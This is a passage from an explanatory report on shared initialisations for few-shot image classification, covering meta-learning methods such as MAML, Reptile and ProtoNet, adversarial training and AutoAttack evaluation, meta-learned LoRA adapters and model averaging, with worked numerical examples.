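# Shared initialisations, fine-tuning and training from scratch: transfer accuracy and adversarial robustness

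## Three starting points and two measures of accuracy

A neural network that classifies images uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an image's pixel values into a score for each possible label. During training, an algorithm computes a loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong, for each labelled example and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The weights at the start of training are called the initialisation. They affect how accurate the trained classifier is, how many labelled examples and how much computing the training takes, and how easily someone can fool the classifier with a deliberately altered image.

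Suppose a field station wants to tell apart five bird species that no public dataset covers, and has five photographs of each. Those 25 labelled images are very few for a network with millions of weights. How well the network can learn from them depends on its starting weights.

### Random, pretrained and meta-learned weights

The network has two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone is the stack of layers that turns an image into features, a list of numbers that describe the image. The head is the final layer, which turns features into a prediction. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 40 pretrained backbones, writes the classifier as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g is the backbone and h is the head. The backbone contains nearly all the weights. For example, a ResNet-50, a common network with about 25 million weights, produces 2,048 features per image, so a head for five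 species needs only about 10,000 weights.

Training from scratch means training on the target task from random weights. The station's network would have to use 25 photographs to learn everything from edges and colours to the shape of a beak. A network of this size can fit those photographs in a great many ways, most of which will be useless on new photographs.

The station could instead start with weights already trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The old head predicts the wrong labels, so the station replaces it with a new one for its five species. It can then continue training all the weights on its unperturbed photographs, which is standard fine-tuning, or freeze the backbone and train only the head, which is linear probing. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a middle option that trains a small set of the weights or small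 added modules.

A meta-learned initialisation also comes from earlier training on other images, but this training uses many small tasks that imitate the station's situation. It adjusts the starting weights to lower the loss that remains after a few steps of adaptation to each task, whereas ordinary pretraining lowers the loss on the pretraining classes themselves. Both methods produce a shared initialisation, meaning one set of weights from which models for many tasks can start, so the term alone does not show which kind of training was used.

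### Few-shot tasks and benchmarks

Researchers call the station's problem a 5-way 5-shot task. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each. The model adapts to the support set, here the 25 photographs, and is then scored on the query set, which contains separate photographs of the same species. With 15 query photographs per species, the task would use 5 × (5 + 15) = 100 images. Random guessing would score 20%.

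Accuracy on a single task this small is noisy, so researchers average over many tasks. In *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018) averaged over 10,000 tasks for each reported accuracy. They also explain that ordinary classification uses different images of the same classes for training and testing, while few-shot learning uses different classes as well. The support set therefore contains the model's first examples of the test classes.

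Most of the tasks come from two benchmarks, mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS. Mini-ImageNet has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 images each, reduced to 84 × 84 pixels. The usual split assigns 64 base classes to training, 16 to validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop) and 20 novel classes to the final test. Bertinetto and colleagues introduced CIFAR-FS as a quicker alternative, because training a model on mini-ImageNet could take several hours. CIFAR-FS regroups the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels, and *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the same class split for it.

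The novel classes of mini-ImageNet are ImageNet classes, so a backbone pretrained on all of ImageNet has already trained on them. A fair comparison with meta-learning has to pretrain on the 64 base classes only. In both benchmarks, the base and novel classes come from the same collection, so neither measures transfer to photographs that look different in kind from the training photographs, as a field station's might.

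### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the linear score

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. In the most common setting, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most epsilon (ε) on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of its largest single change. An epsilon of 8/255, about 0.031, allows a change of up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which people barely notice.

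An attack of that size can reduce a network's accuracy to zero. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, tested three ordinarily trained meta-learning methods on 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet. Clean accuracy was between 70% and 78%, but accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 0.00% for all three methods.

Random noise does nothing of the sort. As Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, most networks tolerate a great deal of it, yet for virtually any image some tiny, deliberately chosen perturbation changes the answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the contrast to simple arithmetic. Take a model that computes a linear score w·x, multiplying each input by a weight and adding up. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. To raise the score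 as far as the limit allows, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every term then pushes the same way, and the score rises by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the worst-case change in the output is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. Each pixel contributes only a small fraction of this. If the attacker chose the signs at random, the contributions would mostly cancel. With all weights of size 0.01, the typical change would then be about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller. The worst-case change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so it is greater for larger images if the weights stay the same size.

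Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave largely linearly, but that part of their account has not held up so well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along adversarial directions than along random ones, and that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions. The arithmetic of adding up many small changes is exact for linear models but is best taken as an intuition for deep networks.

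### PGD and adversarial training

In a deep network no fixed list of weights connects pixels to scores, so the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

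xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y its true label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and α the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD for defence as well as attack. Their adversarial training looks for weights that do well against the worst allowed perturbation:

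minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], the maximum running over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

E stands for the average over training examples. In practice, the algorithm runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights using the perturbed images instead of the originals. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* estimates that training with ten attack steps takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

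Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps at 8/255 to train a wide ResNet this way on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes. The network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% under a 7-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one. Network size also mattered, because small networks that classified accurately after ordinary training predicted the same class for every image after strong adversarial training.

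The drop from 95.2% to 87.3% raises the question of whether one can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity. Robust error equals natural error, the share of clean images the model gets wrong, plus boundary error, the share it gets right but which lie within ε of the line where the prediction changes. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

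minimise over θ: E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) ], the maximum running over all x′ within ε of x.

The KL divergence measures how much the predicted probabilities for the perturbed image x′ differ from those for the original, and β (1/λ in the paper) sets the weight of that difference. Since the KL term does not contain the label y, unlabelled images can contribute to it, which could suit a field station with many unsorted photographs.

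A toy example from the same paper shows how far accuracy and robustness can come apart. Let the inputs be points on a line, with a label that flips every ε. A classifier that gets every point right has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can always push a point into the neighbouring stretch. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack makes it worse. Real data are kinder. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a 20-step PGD attack and ε = 0.031, Zhang and colleagues measured the following:

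| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing the value from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Increasing it further to 5 adds only 6 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5.

Neither loss depends on where the weights come from. Robust fine-tuning means starting from pretrained weights and training on perturbed examples of the target task.

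### Why AutoAttack is the stronger test

When an attack fails on an image, a better attack might still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack overstates it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified several weaknesses in PGD. Its fixed step size can leave it stuck at a mediocre perturbation, and more steps do not necessarily help. With the usual cross-entropy loss, when a network assigns its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions.

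AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on ratios of score differences, which doesn't change when the network's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search guided by the network's scores instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

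Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. It also reversed some rankings. One CIFAR-10 defence with a reported 68.7% at 8/255 fell to 36.45%, while a model from Mądry and colleagues, reported at 47.04%, fell only to 44.04%. Running PGD for more steps does not close the gap either. Zhang and colleagues had attacked their best CIFAR-10 model with 1,000 steps at ε = 0.031 and measured 56.43%, but AutoAttack lowered this to 53.08%.

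Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, the standard public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, on AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack may still overestimate the robustness of some models, they also invite attacks tailored to individual models. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% at a perturbation size of 8/255.

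*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors spot its altered images almost every time. That is a fair point about deployed systems that have a detector, but it does not make a short PGD run a better measure of the classifier itself. The paper also finds that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. This matters more for this report, because it is another reason not to compare a figure for small CIFAR images with one for full-size photographs.

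### Comparing robust accuracies

A robust accuracy is hard to interpret without its perturbation size. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test several models, including JEM-10, a classifier with a random component. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, JEM-10 kept 9.92% accuracy and the Mądry model kept 44.04%. At 4/255, JEM-10 kept 47.97%, more than the Mądry model kept at 8/255.

No conversion factor can make robustness results at different perturbation sizes comparable, because which of two models is more robust can itself depend on the perturbation size, epsilon. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that, for any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no sizes in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every size on the first list and the other at every size on the second. Both classify every clean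 input correctly. So one model could be more robust at 2/255 and 8/255 but less robust at 4/255. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes plotting robustness against perturbation size instead of reporting a single point, but most studies still report only one or two.

Robust accuracies can generally be ranked only when the dataset, attack and perturbation size all match, so figures at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 belong in separate rankings. The one narrow exception is when one model's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is higher than another's at 4/255 on the same test images. The first model is then more robust at both sizes, because a model's true robust accuracy cannot rise as epsilon grows. The larger limit allows every perturbation the smaller one does. Measured scores support this conclusion only to the extent that the attack at 8/255 was strong enough.

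The main studies of different starting points measure robustness under different settings, so their results can't be compared directly. Goldblum and colleagues tested meta-learned models with 20-step PGD at 8/255 on few-shot tasks, while *A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers fine-tuned models under AutoAttack at 4/255 on six other classification tasks. Even similar scores can come from different settings. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust models score 27% to 64% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 26% to 64% on ImageNet, but the perturbations allowed on ImageNet were half as large.

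## How meta-learning finds a common starting point

Training on the field station's 25 photographs has to be short, because a network soon starts to memorise so few images. Meta-learning searches for starting weights from which such a short run gives good results.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced MAML, the best-known method of this kind, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works with any model that learns by gradient descent. Many later methods are versions of MAML that are simpler or need less computation.

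### MAML step by step

MAML starts from random weights θ and repeats four steps. To prepare a network for tasks like the station's, they would run as follows.

1. Sample a batch of 5-way 5-shot tasks from the training classes.
2. For each task separately, start from θ and take one or a few gradient steps on the support set. With one step of size α, the adapted weights are θ′ = θ − α∇L_S(θ), where L_S is the loss on the support set.
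3. Compute the loss of the adapted weights on the query set, L_Q(θ′).
4. Change the starting weights θ in the direction that lowers the sum of these query losses, and discard the adapted weights.

Step 2 is the inner loop and step 4 is the outer loop. The query images differ from the support images, so starting weights that only make the support set easy to memorise do badly in step 3. After training, the station only needs to run step 2, with its own photographs as the support set.

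The outer loop has to find out how the query loss changes with θ, although the network computes that loss at θ′. Suppose θ moves by a small amount v. The adapted weights then move by v too, but the gradient in step 2 also changes, by Hv, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss. So θ′ moves by v − αHv, or (I − αH)v, where I is the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient for the outer loop is

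∇_θ L_Q(θ′) = (I − αH) · ∇L_Q(θ′),

where the last term is the ordinary gradient of the query loss at the adapted weights. In directions where the support loss curves strongly, αH is large and the factor can be close to zero. The inner step corrects most of an error in those directions anyway, so the starting weights need not be exact there. With several inner steps, the gradient contains one such factor for each step, all multiplied together.

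For a network with 25 million weights, H has 625 trillion entries, but the algorithm needs only the product of H and a vector, which software can compute with one additional backward pass through the network. Finn and colleagues found that leaving out this pass sped up the network computation by roughly 33%. The algorithm also needs memory to keep the intermediate results of every inner step until the outer update. Bertinetto and colleagues point out that the number of inner steps therefore has to stay small.

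### Two tasks and one weight

A model with a single weight, θ, shows what the factor does. Task A has the loss ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Task B has the loss ½ · 3(θ − 4)², which is lowest at θ = 4 and has three times the curvature. The model adapts to a task by taking one gradient step with a step size of 0.25.

Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses before adaptation. The derivative of this sum, θ + 3(θ − 4), is zero at θ = 3, where the total loss is 6. One step from there moves θ to 2.25 on task A and 3.75 on task B. This reduces the total loss to 2.625, nearly all of which comes from task A.

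MAML minimises the total loss after the step. The step multiplies the distance to task A's minimum by 1 − 0.25 · 1 = 0.75 and the distance to task B's minimum by 1 − 0.25 · 3 = 0.25. These are the factors (I − αH) for the two tasks. The loss to minimise is therefore

½(0.75θ)² + ½ · 3(0.25(θ − 4))².

Its derivative, 0.5625θ + 0.1875(θ − 4), is zero at θ = 1. The total loss there is 14 before adaptation, more than twice the loss at the joint-training solution, but falls to 1.125 afterwards. Joint training gives task B three times the weight of task A because an error on B adds more to the loss than an equal error on A. MAML reverses this weighting because a single step removes much less of the error on A than on B.

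### First-order MAML and Reptile

First-order MAML replaces the factor (I − αH) with the identity matrix. It still adapts to each task and computes the query gradient at the adapted weights, but applies that gradient unchanged to the starting weights. In the example, the gradients at the adapted weights are 0.75θ for task A and 0.75(θ − 4) for task B. They sum to zero at θ = 2, which is between the joint-training solution and MAML's.

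Finn and colleagues found that first-order MAML, which leaves out the second derivatives, was about as accurate as full MAML on real images. With a small network of four convolutional layers on 5-way mini-ImageNet, full MAML reached 48.70% with one example per class and 63.11% with five. First-order MAML reached 48.07% and 63.15%, well within the margins of error. As a partial explanation, they cite the observation by Goodfellow and colleagues that such networks are locally almost linear, which would make most of the second derivatives close to zero.

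Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, went further with a method called Reptile. It needs neither a query set nor a derivative through the adaptation. The algorithm samples a task, trains on it for k steps to get weights θ̃, and moves the starting weights part of the way towards them:

θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ).

Here ε is the size of the outer step, not the perturbation size. With k = 1, the average move is the average gradient, so Reptile is the same as joint training. With more steps, the two methods differ. In the example, two inner steps shrink the distance to task A's minimum to 0.75² = 0.5625 times its original size, and the distance to task B's to 0.25² = 0.0625 times. The pulls on the starting weight are then 0.4375θ and 0.9375(θ − 4), which balance at about θ = 2.73. As k grows, the balance point approaches 2, halfway between the minima, because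 training on each task ends nearer to that task's minimum.

| Method | Starting weight θ | Total loss before adaptation | Total loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 3 | 6 | 2.625 |
| Reptile, two inner steps | 2.73 | 6.15 | 2.24 |
| First-order MAML | 2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| MAML | 1 | 14 | 1.125 |

The example shows that the best weights before adaptation can be a poor place to adapt from, but the size of the effect depends on the number and size of the adaptation steps. With a step size of 1/3, one step solves task B exactly, and MAML would start at task A's minimum. After ten steps of size 0.25, even the joint-training start has a total loss of about 0.014, so a better start could improve little. The example also has constant curvature and no tasks beyond the two it trains on. Most importantly, it has no separate support and query images, so it can't show whether learning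 from one photograph of a species helps the model with the next.

Nichol and colleagues analysed that missing part by expanding each method's update in powers of the step size α. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients on two batches of images from the same task. If their inner product g₁ · g₂ is positive, a step that lowers the loss on one batch also lowers it on the other. In all three methods, the expected update contains one term that lowers the average loss, as in joint training, and another that increases this inner product. For two batches, the weight of the inner-product term relative to the joint-training term is 2α in MAML, α in first-order MAML and α/2 in Reptile. The approximation holds only while α times the number of steps is small.

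Their experiments on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, fit this account. Two-step Reptile learned noticeably worse than two-step first-order MAML, and both improved with more batches. First-order MAML was sensitive to how the batches were chosen, and its accuracy dropped when the last batch reused images from earlier ones, while Reptile's did not. The analysis also weakens the contrast with ordinary pretraining, since plain stochastic gradient descent takes successive steps on different batches and so its updates contain a similar inner-product term. Nichol and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why fine-tuning from ImageNet weights works so well.

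On mini-ImageNet, Reptile reached 47.07% accuracy with one example per class and 62.74% with five, slightly below the MAML figures. But Finn and colleagues had scored MAML transductively, so the network classified all of a task's query images at once and could use statistics of the whole set. Scored in the same way, Reptile reached 49.97% and 65.99%, above MAML on both. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) nonetheless cautions that Reptile may do a bit worse than MAML in some settings. Reptile still attracts users because it needs little computation. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025), on finding accounts that one person runs under several names, chose it over MAML for that reason.

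Joint training can do much worse than in the two-task example. Finn and colleagues trained small networks on sine waves of varying height and phase, then fine-tuned them on a few points from a new wave. A network pretrained on all the waves together overfitted badly when given five points. The MAML network recovered the curve, even when all the points lay in one half of the range. In a variant by Nichol and colleagues, the waves average to zero everywhere, so the best a jointly trained network can do is always predict zero. These tasks are unusually hard for joint training because the same input requires a different output in each. Ordinary pretraining on images avoids this conflict by giving each class its own output.

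### Adapting only the head

In the two-loop scheme, the inner loop can use any procedure that turns starting weights and a support set into an adapted model, not just gradient descent, as long as the outer loop can differentiate through it. If the inner loop changes only the head, a short calculation can replace the gradient steps. The backbone then stays fixed within each task, and the outer loop trains it to produce features on which that calculation works well. ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet are three methods of this kind that recur in the robustness studies.

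ProtoNet is the simplest. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, average the features of each class's support images to get a prototype c. A new image goes to the class with the nearest prototype. For an image with features z, the negative squared distance is

−‖z − c‖² = −‖z‖² + 2c · z − ‖c‖².

The first term is the same for every class and does not affect the choice. The remaining terms form a linear head with weights 2c and bias −‖c‖², so for the station's task ProtoNet computes the head from five averages.

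With a four-layer network, ProtoNet reached 49.42% on 5-way 1-shot mini-ImageNet and 68.20% on 5-shot. The 5-shot figure is about five points above MAML's, but ProtoNet's network had 64 filters per layer, twice as many as Finn and colleagues used. Training also differed. Snell and colleagues got better results on 5-way tests by training on 20-way tasks than by training on 5-way tasks, perhaps because telling more classes apart requires finer distinctions.

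R2-D2, the method of Bertinetto and colleagues, fits the head by ridge regression, which finds the linear map from features to labels with the smallest squared error plus a penalty on large weights. If X holds the features of the support images, one image per row, and Y their labels, the solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 2,048 features, this means inverting a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix for every task. An algebraic identity, the Woodbury formula, gives the same W in another form:

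W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y.

The matrix to invert now has one row per support image, so for the station it is only 25 × 25. Having few examples usually makes learning harder, but here it makes the inverse quick to compute. The outer loop learns λ along with the backbone. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (Raymond, 2025) describes a later method that meta-learns the starting weights, the optimiser and the loss function together.

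MetaOptNet, from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, uses a support vector machine as its head, a linear classifier that separates the classes by as wide a margin as possible. A solver has to find the answer step by step because no formula gives it directly. The problem is convex with a single best solution, and the conditions that solution satisfies are enough to work out how it changes with the features. The outer loop therefore does not need the solver's intermediate steps, so MetaOptNet does not have to store them, whereas MAML must store its inner steps. The solver works with a version of the problem that has one variable for each combination of support image and class, or 125 for the station, regardless of how many features the backbone produces. Solving it took about as long as computing the features with a 12-layer ResNet.

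### Fast learning or reusable features

If a fixed backbone is enough for these methods, MAML may not need to adapt its backbone either. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) gives two possible explanations for why MAML works. Its starting weights might allow rapid learning, so that a few training steps substantially change the features to suit each task. Or they might already produce features that suit most tasks, leaving only the head to learn. The head always has to change, because its first output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next.

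"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" trained a four-layer network with MAML on mini-ImageNet, then froze part or all of the backbone when adapting to test tasks. Freezing the entire backbone lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 46.3% on 5-way 1-shot tasks and from 63.1% to 61.0% on 5-way 5-shot tasks. The paper also compared each layer's outputs before and after adaptation, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The backbone layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5, a pattern already present a third of the way through training.

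ANIL, short for "almost no inner loop", adapts only the head during training as well. It reached 46.7% and 61.5% on the same tasks. Each training iteration was 1.7 times faster on average, and each test iteration 4.1 times faster. Raghu and colleagues then removed the head from the trained network and classified each query image by comparing its features with those of the support images, without any adaptation. This scored 48.0% and 62.2%. On these benchmarks, a MAML initialisation therefore works mainly as a good feature extractor. Ordinary pretraining also supplies one, but trains the features differently.

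To compare ways of training the features, Raghu and colleagues used this same headless test on backbones trained in different ways:

| How the backbone was trained | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| ANIL | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary classification of all training classes | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| Comparison of features, with no head | 38.3% | 43.0% |
| No training, random weights | 32.9% | 43.2% |
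| Many tasks at once, sharing one head | 26.5% | 34.2% |

The poor result for multi-task training in the last row comes from using one head for all tasks. The same output then stands for different classes from task to task, so the network gets contradictory labels, much as in the sine-wave experiment. Multi-task training with a separate head for each task avoids this problem. The gap between meta-learning and ordinary classification was measured on one small network with one way of using its features, which is not enough to tell which makes the better starting point.

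The evidence is weaker for Raghu and colleagues' conclusion that a head is important during training. ProtoNet also trains by comparing features, without a separately learned head, yet it reached 68.20% on 5-shot mini-ImageNet. Raghu and colleagues compared features by the angle between them, but Snell and colleagues found that squared distance worked much better. The 43.0% result may be due more to the similarity measure than to the missing head.

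It is uncertain how far feature reuse extends beyond these benchmarks. Raghu and colleagues note that they mainly tested on Omniglot and mini-ImageNet, where training and test classes come from the same collection. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes contrary evidence from BOIL, a variant that adapts the backbone in the inner loop and keeps the head fixed. BOIL outperforms MAML and ANIL when the test tasks come from a different dataset from the training tasks. This cross-dataset test would be more relevant for a station whose night-time camera images look nothing like ImageNet photographs.

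### Meta-learned adapters for language models

Large language models have so many weights that adapting all of them for each task takes a lot of computing resources. A common alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes (W₀ + BA)x. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536 trainable weights instead of about 16.8 million. According to *HRP* (2025), users normally set one of the two matrices to zero and the other to random values at the start. BA is then zero, and training begins exactly at the pretrained model.

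Most proposals for a better starting point don't use a collection of tasks. *TLoRA* (2026) divides them into methods that use the pretrained weights and methods that use data. Of the methods that use the weights, PiSSA builds the adapter from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix and MiLoRA from the weakest, which suggests that researchers haven't yet settled what makes a good starting point. LoRA-GA, which uses data, matches the adapter's first gradients to those of full fine-tuning. The gains from these methods may also depend on how well researchers tuned the plain LoRA they compared against. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) suggests in its subtitle that plain LoRA may be enough.

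A few recent papers do meta-learn the adapter. *MeTA-LoRA* (2025) applies the two loops almost unchanged. In each round, the algorithm samples several tasks and copies a shared adapter for each one. It trains each copy for k steps on its task's support set, computes gradients on the query sets at the adapted weights, and combines these gradients to update the shared adapter. The pretrained model stays fixed, so only the adapter's starting point is meta-learned. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) also combines LoRA with meta-learning, using a Bayesian method.

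*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) compares meta-learning a starting point for LoRA with meta-learning and adapting all the weights. The low-rank version did very well in comparison, especially on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset on which the full version had suffered from a shortage of data. The paper's tentative explanation is that limiting the rank prevents overfitting. If that is right, a small adapter could be better suited to meta-learning than a whole network, and also require less compute. However, results on two datasets are weak evidence for a general rule.

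### Averaging fine-tuned models

Multi-task pretraining is the most direct way to get a shared starting point without an inner loop. It trains one backbone on many tasks at once, usually with a head for each. Choshen, Venezian and colleagues (2022), in *Fusing finetuned models for better pretraining*, cite earlier work on language models in which the benefit became consistent once there were many tasks. But multi-task pretraining requires all the tasks' data in one place and enough computing power to train on them together. Choshen and colleagues wanted instead to use the many models that other people have already fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

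Their method, fusing, averages each weight across these models and uses the result as the starting point for a new task. Reptile does the same averaging when run on a batch of tasks with ε = 1, where the new starting point is exactly the average of the adapted weights. In the two-task example, averaging two fully trained models gives (0 + 4)/2 = 2, which Reptile approaches as its inner runs get longer.

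Choshen and colleagues tested fusing with T5, a language model, on 30 English text-classification datasets. These formed a general group, a group on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and a group of Twitter tasks. The main alternative was to start from a single model already fine-tuned on another task. They chose the one with the largest training set and always excluded the target task. The accuracies below use models fine-tuned on the general group:

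| Starting point | General tasks | Inference tasks | Twitter tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 63.81% | 67.66% | 55.73% |
| Average of fine-tuned models | 68.12% | 67.95% | 54.71% |
| One fine-tuned model | 72.76% | 70.29% | 56.39% |

The paper's own figures contradict its claim that fusing is consistently better than the pretrained model. On Twitter tasks, the average scored below the pretrained model whichever group supplied the fine-tuned models, and almost three points below when they came from the Twitter group. In every combination, a single well-chosen model beat the average of all available models.

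The stronger argument for fusing models is reliability. When training included weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the single model lost its advantage on the general tasks, scoring 61.7% compared with 61.6% for the pretrained model and 65.1% for the average. Choosing which models to average also helped. Pairs often did better than either model alone, and one pair gave the best result of all.

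It is not obvious why averaging works, because a network's output does not depend linearly on its weights. A network built from the average of two networks' weights need not behave like an average of the two networks. Choshen and colleagues say that little theory supports averaging and that it probably fails in general. They suspect that it works here because all the models started from the same pretrained weights. *Model soups* (2022) found that averaging also works when the models share a single target task and their average is used as the finished classifier rather than as a new starting point.

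Fusing updates the starting point once, whereas Reptile updates it thousands of times. Choshen and colleagues proposed alternating between fusing and fine-tuning as future work, and several of them developed the idea in ColD Fusion (2022). Contributors fine-tune copies of a shared model on their own data, which they don't have to share. A central repository then averages the resulting models, and the average becomes the starting point for the next round.

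### Shared directions in weight space

Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights may also share the directions in which they move away from those weights. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, looked for such directions in more than 1,200 networks, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, 500 vision transformers (a type of image network) and 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B. For each architecture, they lined up the models' weights layer by layer, subtracted the average, and used a form of principal component analysis to find the directions in which the models differ most.

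A few directions accounted for most of the variation, although the models had learned different tasks from different data. With these directions known, training for a new task could mean choosing a coefficient for each one instead of adjusting every weight, and storing a model would mean storing its coefficients. The average and the directions would then serve the same purpose as the starting point in meta-learning. A collection of existing models replaces the inner loop, as in fusing.

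The directions can be called "universal" only within a single architecture, because no current method can compare subspaces across architectures. Their quality depends on how many models are available and how well those models were trained. Networks trained from scratch, including ResNet-50s, are stronger evidence than models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, which might be expected to resemble one another anyway.

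The paper's theory bounds the error in estimating a shared subspace from T tasks. One part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the other depends on how accurately each model has learned its own task. As Kaushik and colleagues state, this does not prove that a small shared subspace exists, which remains an empirical claim. They also suggest that networks which converge on the same subspace may have the same failure modes.

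## Clean accuracy when labelled examples are few

The field station can start its five-species bird classifier from meta-learned weights or from ordinary pretrained ones. Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about which gives higher clean accuracy. Both usually beat random weights easily, but which of the two is better has depended on the size of the network, the number of examples and how each study trained the new head.

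### The first results for MAML

On 5-way mini-ImageNet, Finn and colleagues compared MAML with ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on each support set. The fine-tuned network scored 28.86% with one example per class and 49.79% with five, while MAML scored 48.70% and 63.11%. Random guessing scores 20%, so pretraining seemed to help very little when each class had one example.

Another baseline, a nearest-neighbour classifier, gave reason to doubt this. It assigns each query image the label of the most similar support image, and it scored 41.08% and 51.04%. If comparing images worked that well, fine-tuning should have scored more than 28.86%. Finn and colleagues had also taken both baselines from an earlier paper by Ravi and Larochelle instead of training them alongside MAML.

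The case for MAML was stronger in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. Finn and colleagues trained simulated robots to run forwards in some tasks and backwards in others. MAML adapted much faster than a network pretrained on all the tasks, and the pretrained network sometimes did worse than one with random weights. Like the sine waves, these tasks conflict with one another in a way that image classes do not, so the results provide little evidence about the station's problem.

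### A stronger baseline

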